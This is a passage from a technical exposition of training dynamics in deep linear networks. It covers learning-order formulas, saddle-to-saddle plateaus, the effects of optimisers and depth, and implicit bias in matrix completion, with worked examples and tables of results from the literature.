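So the order in which modes disappear can depend on the depth. Suppose mode A has $\eta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, and mode B has $\eta=1.8$ and $\kappa=0.5$. With two layers, their thresholds are 2 and 1.8, so B disappears first as $\mu$ grows. With three layers, the thresholds are 1 and 1.09, so A disappears first. In very deep networks, modes disappear approximately in order of increasing $\eta^2/\kappa$, the amount by which learning a mode reduces the squared error.

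The condition on the eigenvectors is strict. Ladewig and colleagues point out that a finite sample of data does not satisfy it even if the underlying distribution does. They expect the general case to behave similarly, based on earlier numerical work and an approximate calculation for a network with one hidden layer and data that nearly satisfy the condition.

| Inputs | Outputs | What is solved |
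|---|---|---|
| whitened | any number | all stationary points and their types (Chen and colleagues) |
| sharing directions with $\Sigma_{YX}$ | any number | thresholds and stationary points (Ladewig and colleagues) |
| any covariance | one | the global minima up to one scalar, also with noise (Ziyin and colleagues) |
| any covariance | more than one | no closed form |

In the unsolved case, a numerical method can still reliably find the global minimum for a two-layer network, because the loss as a function of the end-to-end map is a squared error plus a nuclear norm penalty, which is convex for any inputs. With three or more layers this loss is not convex, and Chen and colleagues leave general inputs to future work.

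In 2021, before these formulas existed, Mehta and colleagues showed numerically that weight decay can create local minima that are not global in deep linear networks. They treated the gradient equations as a system of polynomial equations and searched for solutions with tools from algebraic geometry. According to Ziyin and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues used a more complicated penalty than ordinary weight decay and proved that it makes all stationary points isolated. Ordinary weight decay does not do this, because the hidden layers can still be rotated without changing the loss. For whitened inputs, the formula of Chen and colleagues now gives the exact penalties at which weight decay creates local minima that are not global.

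## Predicting the order and speed of learning

When a network with small weights trains without weight decay, its loss curve often looks like a staircase, with long flat stretches between sudden drops. For deep linear networks we can calculate when each drop comes and how far the loss falls. The calculation uses gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously downhill. Like Saxe and colleagues, we train on half the loss, so that each layer follows

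$$\frac{dW_l}{dt}=-W_{L:l+1}^\top\,E\,W_{l-1:1}^\top .$$

Times are therefore twice as long as in the earlier calculation of escape from points A and B, which used the full loss. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ takes $1/\eta$ steps per unit of time.

### What gradient flow conserves

The multiplications that proved balance under weight decay work here too. They make the right-hand sides for layers $l$ and $l+1$ equal, so

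$$\frac{dW_l}{dt}W_l^\top=W_{l+1}^\top\frac{dW_{l+1}}{dt}.$$

Adding the transpose to each side turns them into the derivatives of $W_lW_l^\top$ and $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Bigl(W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top\Bigr)=0 .$$

The derivation does not depend on the form of $E$, so the law holds for any inputs and any differentiable loss on the end-to-end map. Each difference is a symmetric $d_l \times d_l$ matrix. Wendin and Altafini count at most $\tfrac12\sum_l d_l(d_l+1)$ conserved numbers over the hidden layers. In the running example, which has twelve weights, this bound is six.

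If all weights start at a scale of about 0.01, the differences are about $10^{-4}$ and stay that small while the layers grow to order 1. A network that starts small therefore ends up nearly balanced, whatever its exact starting weights. One that starts with $W_1=3I$ and $W_2=0$ keeps the difference $-9I$ throughout training.

### One equation for each mode

Suppose the weights are balanced and their outer directions are those of the target's modes. Each layer then has the same form as at a balanced stationary point, except that the strengths change during training. With whitened inputs, $E$ is diagonal in the directions of the modes. Nothing mixes the modes, and each one follows

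$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^{L-1}(y-a^L),$$

where $y$ is the mode's strength in the target and $a$ its strength in each layer. Its strength in the end-to-end map is $s=a^L$, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=L\,s^{\,2-2/L}\,(y-s).$$

The factor $y-s$ is the part of the mode the network has yet to learn, and $s^{2-2/L}$ measures how much of the gradient gets through the other layers. With a single layer, the exponent is zero and every mode closes the same fraction of its gap per unit of time. With two or more layers, a mode that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then rises quickly and levels off at $y$.

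For $L=2$ Saxe and colleagues solve the equation exactly. From a starting strength $s_0$,

$$s(t)=\frac{y\,e^{2yt}}{e^{2yt}-1+y/s_0},\qquad t=\frac1{2y}\ln\frac{s\,(y-s_0)}{s_0\,(y-s)} .$$

They also simulated a two-layer network from small random weights, which are not aligned with the target, and found that the formula approximates its learning curves well. The equation can be integrated at any depth, but the expressions get complicated.

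A rougher estimate is often enough. While $s$ is small, $da/dt\approx y\,a^{L-1}$. Starting from a layer scale $\alpha$, the mode reaches order 1 after about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{y}\quad(L=2),\qquad \frac{1}{(L-2)\,y\,\alpha^{L-2}}\quad(L\ge3).$$

For the running example with all layers at $0.01\,I$, the estimates are 50 for the strong mode and 100 for the weak one. A two-layer version with the same layer scale gives 2.3 and 4.6. The exact equation gives times close to these:

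| Layers | Strong mode half learnt | Weak mode half learnt | Strong mode from 10% to 90% | Weak mode from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

With three layers, the loss stays at 5 for about 50 units of time, falls to 1 within one or two units, stays there for about another 50, and then falls to 0. With a step size of 0.01, each flat stretch lasts about 5,000 steps. The network spends the first stretch near the origin and the second near point A, both of which are non-strict saddles. The two-layer network learns the weak mode so soon after the strong one that its loss curve has only a slight shoulder at 1.

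The weak mode keeps growing even while the loss is flat. When the three-layer network reaches point A at $t\approx50$, the weak mode's layer strength has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, and it needs another $1/0.02=50$ units of time to be learned. The second plateau is therefore shorter than the time a network with only the weak mode would take to escape the origin.

The strongest mode may not be learned first if the modes start at different scales. If all three layers start at $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,0.03)$, the weak mode has a head start. The estimated learning times are then 50 for the strong mode and 33 for the weak one, and the loss falls from 5 to 4 before it falls to 0. Scaling all the starting weights down does not change this order, because with three layers both times grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. With two layers, scaling them down far enough puts the strong mode first, because the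 head start only subtracts a constant from $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

### How depth changes the steps

A network learns modes of similar strength one after the other only if its starting scale $\alpha$ is very small. For example, if the strengths are 1.1 and 1, we might want a gap of 5 units of time between learning them. With two layers the gap is $(1-\tfrac1{1.1})\ln(1/\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ must be about $10^{-24}$. With three layers it is $(1-\tfrac1{1.1})/\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.018$ is small enough. Deep networks therefore show separate steps at starting scales people might use in practice, where two-layer networks often blur the steps together.

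At a fixed layer scale, every additional layer beyond the second multiplies the escape time by roughly $1/\alpha$. Saxe and colleagues instead fix the starting strength $s_0$ of the whole product, which makes each layer's starting weights larger as the network gets deeper. In continuous time the network then learns faster and faster as the depth grows without limit. But the curvature at the solution is $L\,y^{2-2/L}$, so the largest stable step shrinks in proportion to $1/L$, and the number of steps approaches a finite limit. For a mode with $y=1$, $s_0=0.001$ and steps of size $1/L$, the mode equation gives:

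| Weight matrices | Time until half learnt | Steps until half learnt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 27 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 315 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 893 |
| limit of infinite depth | 0 | 1,005 |

As depth grows, the training time approaches a limit of about $1/s_0$ steps, so a very deep network trains fast if the product of its layers starts near 1. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and picked the best of twenty step sizes for each depth. The training times levelled off as depth increased, as the theory predicts.

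Training time did not grow with depth when every layer started as a random orthogonal matrix. The product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. Training time did grow with depth when the layers started as random Gaussian matrices, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, because a long product of such matrices stretches a few directions and shrinks most others almost to zero.

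Networks with one unit per layer are the worst case. Their end-to-end map is the product of their $L$ weights, and the logarithm of a standard Gaussian weight's absolute value averages $-0.635$. With 20 layers the product is typically about $3\times10^{-6}$, and the gradient of each weight is about as small. Shamir proved that, for standard random initialisations, the number of steps gradient descent needs on such chains grows exponentially with depth. Wide networks can avoid this because their random layers preserve the lengths of vectors much better.

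### Alignment before the loss moves

Random weights are not aligned with the target's modes, so the mode equation needs a reason to apply to them. Near the origin, $E$ is almost exactly $-T$, and a two-layer network follows the linear equations

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}\approx W_2^\top T,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}\approx T\,W_1^\top .$$

Components along a mode of strength $y$ grow like $e^{yt}$, and the strongest mode soon dominates the direction of the weights.

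A network with a single hidden unit and target $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ starts from $W_2=0$ and $W_1=\alpha\,(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with $\alpha=10^{-4}$. Its input weights are initially equal, so they lie at 45 degrees to the first input axis. The solution is $W_1=\alpha\,(\cosh2t,\ \cosh t)/\sqrt2$. At $t=3$ the angle has dropped to 2.9 degrees, but the end-to-end map has a strength of only 0.0002 and the loss has fallen only from 5 to 4.999. The mode is not half learnt until about $t=5.3$. With a smaller $\alpha$, the network would take longer to learn the mode but no longer to align with it.

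Atanasov and colleagues called this phase silent alignment in 2022. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses it for networks whose numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, so there are many modes to learn. The inputs are whitened, the second layer starts at zero, and the first starts as $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times a random matrix with orthonormal rows. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the singular directions of the end-to-end map turn towards those of the target within a time that does not depend on $\rho$, but the loss does not change until times of order $\ln(1/\rho)$. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the network has learnt every mode stronger than $1/(2c)$ by time $t=c\ln(1/\rho)$.

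This agrees with the estimate $\ln(1/\alpha)/y$ for a single mode, since $\alpha=\sqrt{2\rho}$ here. But with so many modes of similar strength, the steps merge, and the loss falls smoothly as the network learns the modes from strongest to weakest. Martin and colleagues checked this in simulations with 500 inputs, where the loss curves for different $\rho$ overlap when time is measured in units of $\ln(1/\rho)$. They analyze only how the network fits the training data, not how well it predicts new data.

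### From saddle to saddle

Researchers call the staircase pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics because the network moves from near one saddle point to near the next, and the rank of its map grows along the way. Gidel and colleagues (2019) analysed it for specially chosen starting weights, and Gissin and colleagues (2020) found it in a simplified model of a deep linear network. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account for deep networks with random starting weights.

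Jacot and colleagues start from Gaussian weights scaled by $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ go to zero. They assume that the strongest mode is unique, but not that the weights are balanced or aligned. In this limit, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path that a network with one unit per layer would take, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. The path ends at a stationary point where every layer has rank 1. In the running example this is point A, so a random start does not lead to the weak mode first, unlike the diagonal start that gave that mode a head start. The result is proved with probability one for two and three layers, but only with probability at least ½ for deeper networks, because the proof does not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

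Jacot and colleagues conjecture that after the first saddle, the flow continues like a greedy algorithm, fitting the data as well as it can with rank 1, then rank 2, and so on until it reaches a global minimum. They name two obstacles to a proof. First, the random start guarantees a generic direction at the origin, but the flow could approach the next saddle along a special direction from which it does not escape as expected. Second, with three or more layers, the saddles after the origin have a different shape. The Hessian is zero at the origin but has three positive eigenvalues at point A, so the analysis of the first escape does not carry over.

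Their numerical experiments support the conjecture. A network with four weight matrices and hidden layers of width 100, trained to recover a $10\times10$ matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries, went through three plateaus before converging.

| Network | Starting weights | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| any depth, whitened inputs | balanced and aligned with the target | every step follows from the mode equation |
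| two layers, whitened inputs | second layer zero, first layer small with random orthonormal rows | the whole sequence (Martin and colleagues) |
| two or three layers | small and Gaussian | the first step, with probability one (Jacot and colleagues) |
| four or more layers | small and Gaussian | the first step, with probability at least ½ (Jacot and colleagues) |
| three or more layers, after the first saddle | small and Gaussian | a conjecture with numerical support |

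Full results also exist for related models. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists proofs for networks with diagonal weight matrices and for two-layer networks under assumptions on the data. *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when gradient descent fits a matrix by a product $YY^\top$ from a small random start, it recovers the matrix's principal components one after another. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem.

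### Large initial weights

The staircase disappears when the weights start large. We can see why in a two-layer network whose mode has strength $a$ in one layer and $b$ in the other. The conserved quantity is $c=a^2-b^2$, and the product $s=ab$ follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(y-s)=\sqrt{c^2+4s^2}\;(y-s).$$

If $c=0$, this is the mode equation for $L=2$. If $|c|$ is much larger than the strengths in the target, the square root is almost constant, and every mode approaches its target strength at the same rate $|c|$. For example, $W_1=3I$ and $W_2=0$ give $|c|=9$. Both modes in the two-layer version of the running example are then half learnt at about $t=0.077$, and the loss falls exponentially from the beginning.

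This example relies on an imbalance between the layers, but a wide network whose weights are not small behaves the same way. Jacot and colleagues let the hidden width $w$ grow and draw each weight with variance $w^{-\gamma}$. If $\gamma<1$, the network starts very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. With three layers and $\gamma=\tfrac23$, for example, the distance to the nearest global minimum shrinks like $w^{-1/3}$, while the distance to the nearest saddle grows like $w^{1/6}$. In this lazy regime, the weights hardly have to move, and the end-to-end map follows ordinary gradient flow on the convex loss, with depth changing only the speed. If $\gamma>1$, the network starts next to the saddle at the origin.

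The common choice $\gamma=1$ lies on the boundary. In experiments with four layers and widths up to 1,000, Jacot and colleagues still saw plateaus at $\gamma=1$, but their length did not depend on the width. For $\gamma>1$, the plateaus got longer as the network got wider. Wendin and Altafini note that width alone does not determine the regime, since carefully chosen starting weights can make a narrow network lazy or keep a very wide one from being lazy.

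### Steps of finite size

Gradient descent conserves the differences between layers only approximately. In one step of size $\eta$, the terms of first order in $\eta$ cancel as before, but terms of order $\eta^2$ remain. For the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(1-vw)^2$ the change has a simple form:

$$v^2-w^2\ \longrightarrow\ (v^2-w^2)\bigl(1-\eta^2(1-vw)^2\bigr).$$

The factor stays close to 1 when the steps are small, but larger steps can shrink the imbalance considerably before the error reaches zero, so that gradient descent ends at a different minimum from gradient flow.

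From $(v,w)=(3,0)$, gradient flow keeps $v^2-w^2=9$ and ends at about $(3.02,\,0.33)$, where the curvature is 9.2. Gradient descent with $\eta=0.25$ cannot settle there because it is stable only where the curvature is below $2/\eta=8$. It overshoots back and forth for several steps, which reduces the imbalance $v^2-w^2$ to about 5.3, and then converges to about $(2.34,\,0.43)$, where the curvature is 5.7. From $(10,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the oscillations grow and the weights diverge.

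The same limit applies to the mode equation, which is reliable when the step size is small compared with $2/(L\,y_1^{2-2/L})$, where $y_1$ is the strength of the target's strongest mode.

### Noise from random batches

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model the noise as a random force whose size depends on the current weights. They assume whitened Gaussian inputs, fresh data in every batch, and weights that stay balanced and aligned. Each mode then again evolves independently. With batches of $b$ examples and random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ in the desired outputs, the strength $s$ spreads at the rate

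$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,L^2\bigl(2(y-s)^2+\sigma^2\bigr)\,s^{\,4-4/L}.$$

The noise along a mode is nearly zero while the mode is small. If the desired outputs contain no errors, it is also zero once the network has learnt the mode, because every example then has zero error. The noise peaks in between, when the network has learnt the fraction $2(L-1)/(3L-2)$ of the mode. That is half the mode for two layers, $\tfrac47$ for three and two thirds in the limit of many layers. So when the noise along one mode peaks, the network is about to finish learning that mode.

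If the desired outputs contain errors, the mode keeps fluctuating around its target strength. For small step sizes the variance is about $\tfrac{\eta L}{2b}\,\sigma^2\,y^{2-2/L}$, so strong modes fluctuate more than weak ones.

In simulations by Corlouer and colleagues, the noise did not change the order of learning, even when the weights were neither exactly balanced nor exactly aligned. But networks typically took longer to learn each mode when trained with random batches than with plain gradient descent. In one comparison, real stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous noise model took about 30. The model is therefore a better guide to when the noise peaks, relative to a mode's progress, than to how long training takes.

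### Optimisers that equalise the gradient

The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. Muon takes the gradient of each weight matrix, averaged over recent steps, and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies a simplified version that skips the averaging and sets these singular values to exactly 1. When this version trains a two-layer linear network from small weights, every mode grows at the same speed. A mode of strength $y$ takes a time proportional to $\sqrt y$ to learn, so the network finishes the weakest mode first.

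In the balanced and aligned case, the gradient of every layer is diagonal in the modes, so after the change each unfinished mode follows $da/dt=1$. It starts near zero and reaches its target when $a^L=y$, at $t=y^{1/L}$. In the running example, the network learns the weak mode at $t=1$ and the strong one at $t=2^{1/3}\approx1.26$, compared with $t=99$ and $t=50$ under gradient flow. At $t=1$ it computes the identity matrix, which has loss 1 like point A but is not a stationary map. The network never comes near a saddle after it leaves the origin, so training has no plateaus.

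*Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption of alignment for two layers. One layer starts at zero and the other at small random values, and the optimiser treats the two gradients separately. The singular values of the product still grow at nearly equal rates. In a simulation with a $60\times70$ target of strengths 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7, all five grew together until each reached its target, whereas plain gradient descent learnt them from the strongest to the weakest.

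Faster learning can come with worse generalisation. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input and seven output formats through a shared hidden layer, using only 14 of the 49 pairings. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the network also got the unseen pairings right, but with the equalised version it memorised the training pairings.

### When depth speeds up training

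Once a network has escaped from the origin, additional layers can speed up learning. The factor $s^{2-2/L}$ in the mode equation slows learning while the map is small but speeds it up when the map is large. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, work out when this speedup matters for a network with one output and unwhitened inputs.

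They assume that the variance of the $i$-th input falls like $i^{-a}$ and its coefficient in the target like $i^{-b}$. A single number, $p=(a+2b-1)/a$, then measures how easy the task is. If $p$ is small, much of the target depends on inputs that vary little, which gradient descent learns slowly. Ordinary regression reduces the loss in proportion to $t^{-p}$. With $L$ layers the loss falls like

$$t^{-pL/(1+p(L-1))}\quad\text{for }p<1,\qquad t^{-p}\quad\text{for }p>1 .$$

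For $p=\tfrac12$ the exponent is 0.5 with one layer, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three, and it approaches 1 as the depth grows. With one, two and three layers, the network has to train about 100, 32 and 22 times as long to cut the loss by a factor of ten.

Training keeps accelerating only while the norm of the end-to-end map keeps growing. On a hard task, the coefficients the network has yet to learn are large in total, so the norm and the training speed both keep increasing. On an easy task, the norm levels off, and depth only changes a constant factor. Watanabe and colleagues also define a rescaled time that runs faster in proportion to $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/L}$. In this rescaled time, the loss falls like $t^{-p}$ at every depth.

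The theorem assumes that the target is exactly linear and noise-free, that the network trains by gradient flow on the whole data distribution, and that the hidden layers are about as wide as the input. Its training time excludes the initial escape from the origin, which takes longer in deeper networks. The power law holds only until the network starts to learn the inputs with the smallest variance. For hard tasks, the result extends to standard random initialisation, but deep networks then need a very large input dimension before the predicted exponent becomes visible.

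Watanabe and colleagues tested the prediction on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, and measured $p\approx0.48$. As predicted, deeper linear networks reduced the loss faster, and their loss curves nearly coincided in rescaled time.

Deeper networks have an advantage in gradient-flow time, but not necessarily in the number of steps. The factor that accelerates the flow also multiplies the curvature of the loss, so the largest stable step shrinks as the map grows. If the step size is a fixed fraction of that limit, the number of steps is proportional to the rescaled time, and by this estimate the loss falls with exponent $p$ in the number of steps at every depth. Deeper networks gain only while the step size is well below the stability limit, as when the same small step is used at every depth.

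## Predicting which solution training selects when many fit the data

In the running example only one end-to-end map has zero loss, but infinitely many do when there are fewer examples than input features. Which one training finds depends on the starting weights, the depth, the step size and the noise in the gradient.

Researchers usually study this on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix $M$ from some of its entries. A film service, for example, knows how some viewers rated some films and wants to predict the other ratings. If $\Omega$ is the set of observed positions, the loss is

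$$\ell(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(W_{ij}-M_{ij})^2,\qquad W=W_L\cdots W_1 .$$

Matrix sensing generalizes matrix completion by letting each observation be a weighted sum $\langle A_i,W\rangle$ of the entries. Menon points out that the completion loss is lowest on a whole flat subspace and does not grow as the unobserved entries go to infinity, so some standard theorems about the convergence of gradient flow do not apply.

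### Three ways to fill in a missing entry

Suppose we know three entries of a 2×2 matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&\varepsilon\end{pmatrix},\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac12 .$$

We could choose the $x$ that minimizes the sum of squares (the squared Frobenius norm), the sum of singular values (the nuclear norm) or the rank. For 2×2 matrices, the squared nuclear norm is $\lVert W\rVert^2+2\lvert\det W\rvert$, which equals $x^2-x+4.25$ for $x\le2$ and is smallest at $x=\tfrac12$. The rank is 1 when the determinant $x/2-1$ is zero, at $x=2$.

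| Criterion | $x$ | Singular values | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest Frobenius norm | 0 | 1.28 and 0.78 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| smallest nuclear norm | ½ | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| lowest rank | 2 | 2.5 and 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

None of these answers is right in general, but they are useful when the true matrix has low rank, because a fraction of the entries can then determine the rest. For example, a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 free parameters. The target of the running example, $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, has full rank. If we hide the 2, all three criteria fill in 0. Training three layers from $0.01\,I$ gives almost the same answer, because the hidden entry stays at $10^{-6}$.

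With a single layer, the gradient with respect to an unobserved entry is zero, so the entry never moves. A one-layer network that starts at zero therefore ends at the Frobenius completion. With two balanced layers, the end-to-end map follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-(WW^\top)^{1/2}G-G\,(W^\top W)^{1/2},$$

where $G$ is the gradient of $\ell$ at $W$. The products mix the entries of $G$, so $x$ changes even though its own entry in $G$ is zero. Cohen and Razin compare this effect to momentum, since it speeds up movement in directions where the map is already large.

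### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, trained factorisations $X=UU^\top$ on random measurements of a 50×50 matrix of rank 2. Many matrices fit the 300 measurements, but gradient descent with small starting weights and small steps still recovered the true one well, even when $U$ was 50×50 and so put no limit on the rank of $X$. They conjectured that as the steps and starting weights shrink to zero, training selects the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit.

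They proved this for measurement matrices $A_i$ that commute, if training starts from a multiple of the identity and reaches zero loss. A case with one measurement shows the mechanism. Let $A=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, and require $2x_1+x_2=2$ for the diagonal entries of $X$. From $X=\alpha I$, gradient flow gives

$$x_1=\alpha e^{4s},\qquad x_2=\alpha e^{2s},$$

where $s$ grows until the measurement fits. So $x_2=\sqrt{\alpha x_1}$, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero, $x_1$ approaches 1 and $x_2$ vanishes. This is the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. By contrast, gradient descent on $X$ itself ends at $(0.8,\,0.4)$, which has the smallest Frobenius norm.

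Measurements of single entries usually do not commute, so the evidence for the conjecture in that case was experimental. Gunasekar and colleagues tested it on a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems with 3×3 positive semidefinite matrices. From small starting weights, most runs ended at solutions with close to the smallest possible nuclear norm. This tendency was weaker when the starting weights had norm 1.

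A test on MovieLens, a public set of about 100,000 film ratings, was less clear:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| explicit minimisation of the nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factorisation had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution but predicted the held-out ratings better. Gunasekar and colleagues noted similar gaps elsewhere and thought they might come from numerical error, from starting weights that were not small enough, or from a weakness in the conjecture.

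### What depth adds

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used linear networks with two, three and four layers to fill in the missing entries of random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. The hidden layers were wide enough to allow full rank, and the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. With many observed entries, networks of every depth recovered the matrix, and so did minimising the nuclear norm directly. With few observed entries, networks with three and four layers were clearly more accurate than those with two. In this case, networks of every depth had a higher nuclear norm than the solution that minimised it, but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter.

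Arora and colleagues extended the theorem for commuting measurements to any depth, so in that setting deep networks also select the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. In some of these problems, the selected matrix is not a local minimum of the Schatten quasi-norms that weight decay produces, which are closer to the rank than the nuclear norm is. Training a deeper network therefore does not, in general, minimise a norm closer to the rank. Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm describes the bias, and studied the path of training instead.

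For balanced weights, they showed that the factor $L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}$ from the mode equation also applies to each singular value $\sigma$ in matrix completion and sensing. We can see the effect on the measurement $2x_1+x_2=2$. If both entries of the end-to-end map start at $10^{-6}$, training ends at:

| Layers | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.0000 | 0.000008 |
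| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.000002 |

Networks with two or more layers all approach the same limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, but three layers get much closer to it than two from the same start. Adding more layers helps little. This fits the experiments of Arora and colleagues, in which smaller starting weights lowered the effective rank at depth two but made no visible difference at depths three and four.

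### A case where every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with the 2×2 problem above at $\varepsilon=0$. The matrices that fit are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and their determinant is always $-1$. Every norm grows without limit as $x$ goes to infinity, and the Frobenius and nuclear norms are smallest at $x=0$. The larger singular value grows with $\lvert x\rvert$, while the smaller one is its reciprocal, so the matrix gets ever closer to rank 1 without reaching it. A preference for small norms therefore keeps $x$ bounded, and a preference for low rank sends it to infinity.

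Their theorem covers gradient flow from balanced weights at any depth of two or more. Under balance, a singular value that starts above zero cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant of the map keeps its sign. If the determinant starts positive, then $x\,w_{22}>w_{12}w_{21}$ throughout training. As the loss falls to zero, $w_{12}$ and $w_{21}$ approach 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, so

$$\lvert x\rvert\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\sqrt{2\ell})^2}{\sqrt{2\ell}}$$

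once $2\ell<1$. At a loss of 0.00005, for example, $\lvert x\rvert$ is at least 98.

For common random initialisations the determinant is positive with probability ½, however small the weights are. The sign really matters. Consider two layers with the starting map

$$\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a negative determinant. Gradient flow only rescales this map until it fits, so $x$ stays at 0, which is the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. From $\alpha I$, the same network drives $x$ to infinity.

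The theorem covers the case where the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved that this happens for two layers starting from $\alpha I$, and found the same in experiments with deeper networks and random initialization. The missing entry grew further with greater depth, better-balanced layers, smaller initial weights and smaller steps. If $\varepsilon$ is not zero, the guarantee is a finite lower bound on the entry's size instead of divergence. The bound is about $1/\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$ for small $\varepsilon$.

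### Greedy learning, one rank at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the implicit bias of gradient descent as an algorithm called Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It starts at the zero map and trains a rank-1 factorisation until the loss stops improving. If the loss is not yet at its minimum, the algorithm adds one column to the factors in the direction of steepest descent and trains again at rank 2, and so on. They argue that gradient flow on a two-layer network follows the same path as the starting weights approach zero.

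For $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ we can follow the algorithm by hand. At the zero map, the negative gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 1.28 and 0.78. The first stage starts in the direction of the stronger one, $(0.62,\,0.79)$, and trains a matrix of rank 1. A matrix of rank 1 fits all three entries, so the algorithm stops there with $x=2$. The nuclear norm is then 2.5, while the smallest possible value is 2.

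This is essentially their counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. They state it for a 4×4 symmetric matrix whose upper right block is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&R\\R&?\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $R=2$, the block is our problem multiplied by 2, with its rows and columns in reverse order. For $R=100$, training selects a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002, although a matrix with nuclear norm 400 also fits the data. The 3×3 grid in the 2017 paper was too small to include this example.

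Li and colleagues have proved only part of the greedy path. For two layers, their proof of the first stage assumes only a unique strongest direction at the zero map. If that stage ends at a global minimum, gradient flow started from vanishing weights ends there too, under mild conditions on the loss. For later stages, they assume that the flow approaches each saddle point in a way that lets it leave along the strongest direction. For three or more layers, they prove only the first stage, starting from a multiple of the identity.

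In experiments on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights shrank, in all 20 runs at each scale. Deeper networks passed much closer to the intermediate saddle points.

The strongest direction must be unique. At $\varepsilon=0$, both singular values of the negative gradient are 1, and we saw that the outcome then depends on the starting weights. Ties can also prevent training from reaching a low-rank solution. Suppose we observe only the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix and both are 1. From $\alpha I$, the layers stay diagonal and training ends at the identity, which has rank 2, even though the matrix with a 1 in every position also fits and has rank 1. Training therefore does not always minimise the rank, even as the starting weights shrink to zero.

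### Where a norm does describe the bias

In a diagonal linear network, all weight matrices are diagonal and the output is a single sum, so the coefficient $k_i$ of each input is a product of $L$ numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow selects the coefficients that minimise

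$$\sum_i\bigl(t_i^+k_i^++t_i^-k_i^-\bigr),$$

where $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of $k_i$. This is a weighted $\ell_1$ norm (a sum of absolute values), and for three or more layers its weights $t_i^\pm$ depend on the proportions of the starting weights. Each $t_i$ measures how far a coefficient has to travel before it becomes noticeable.

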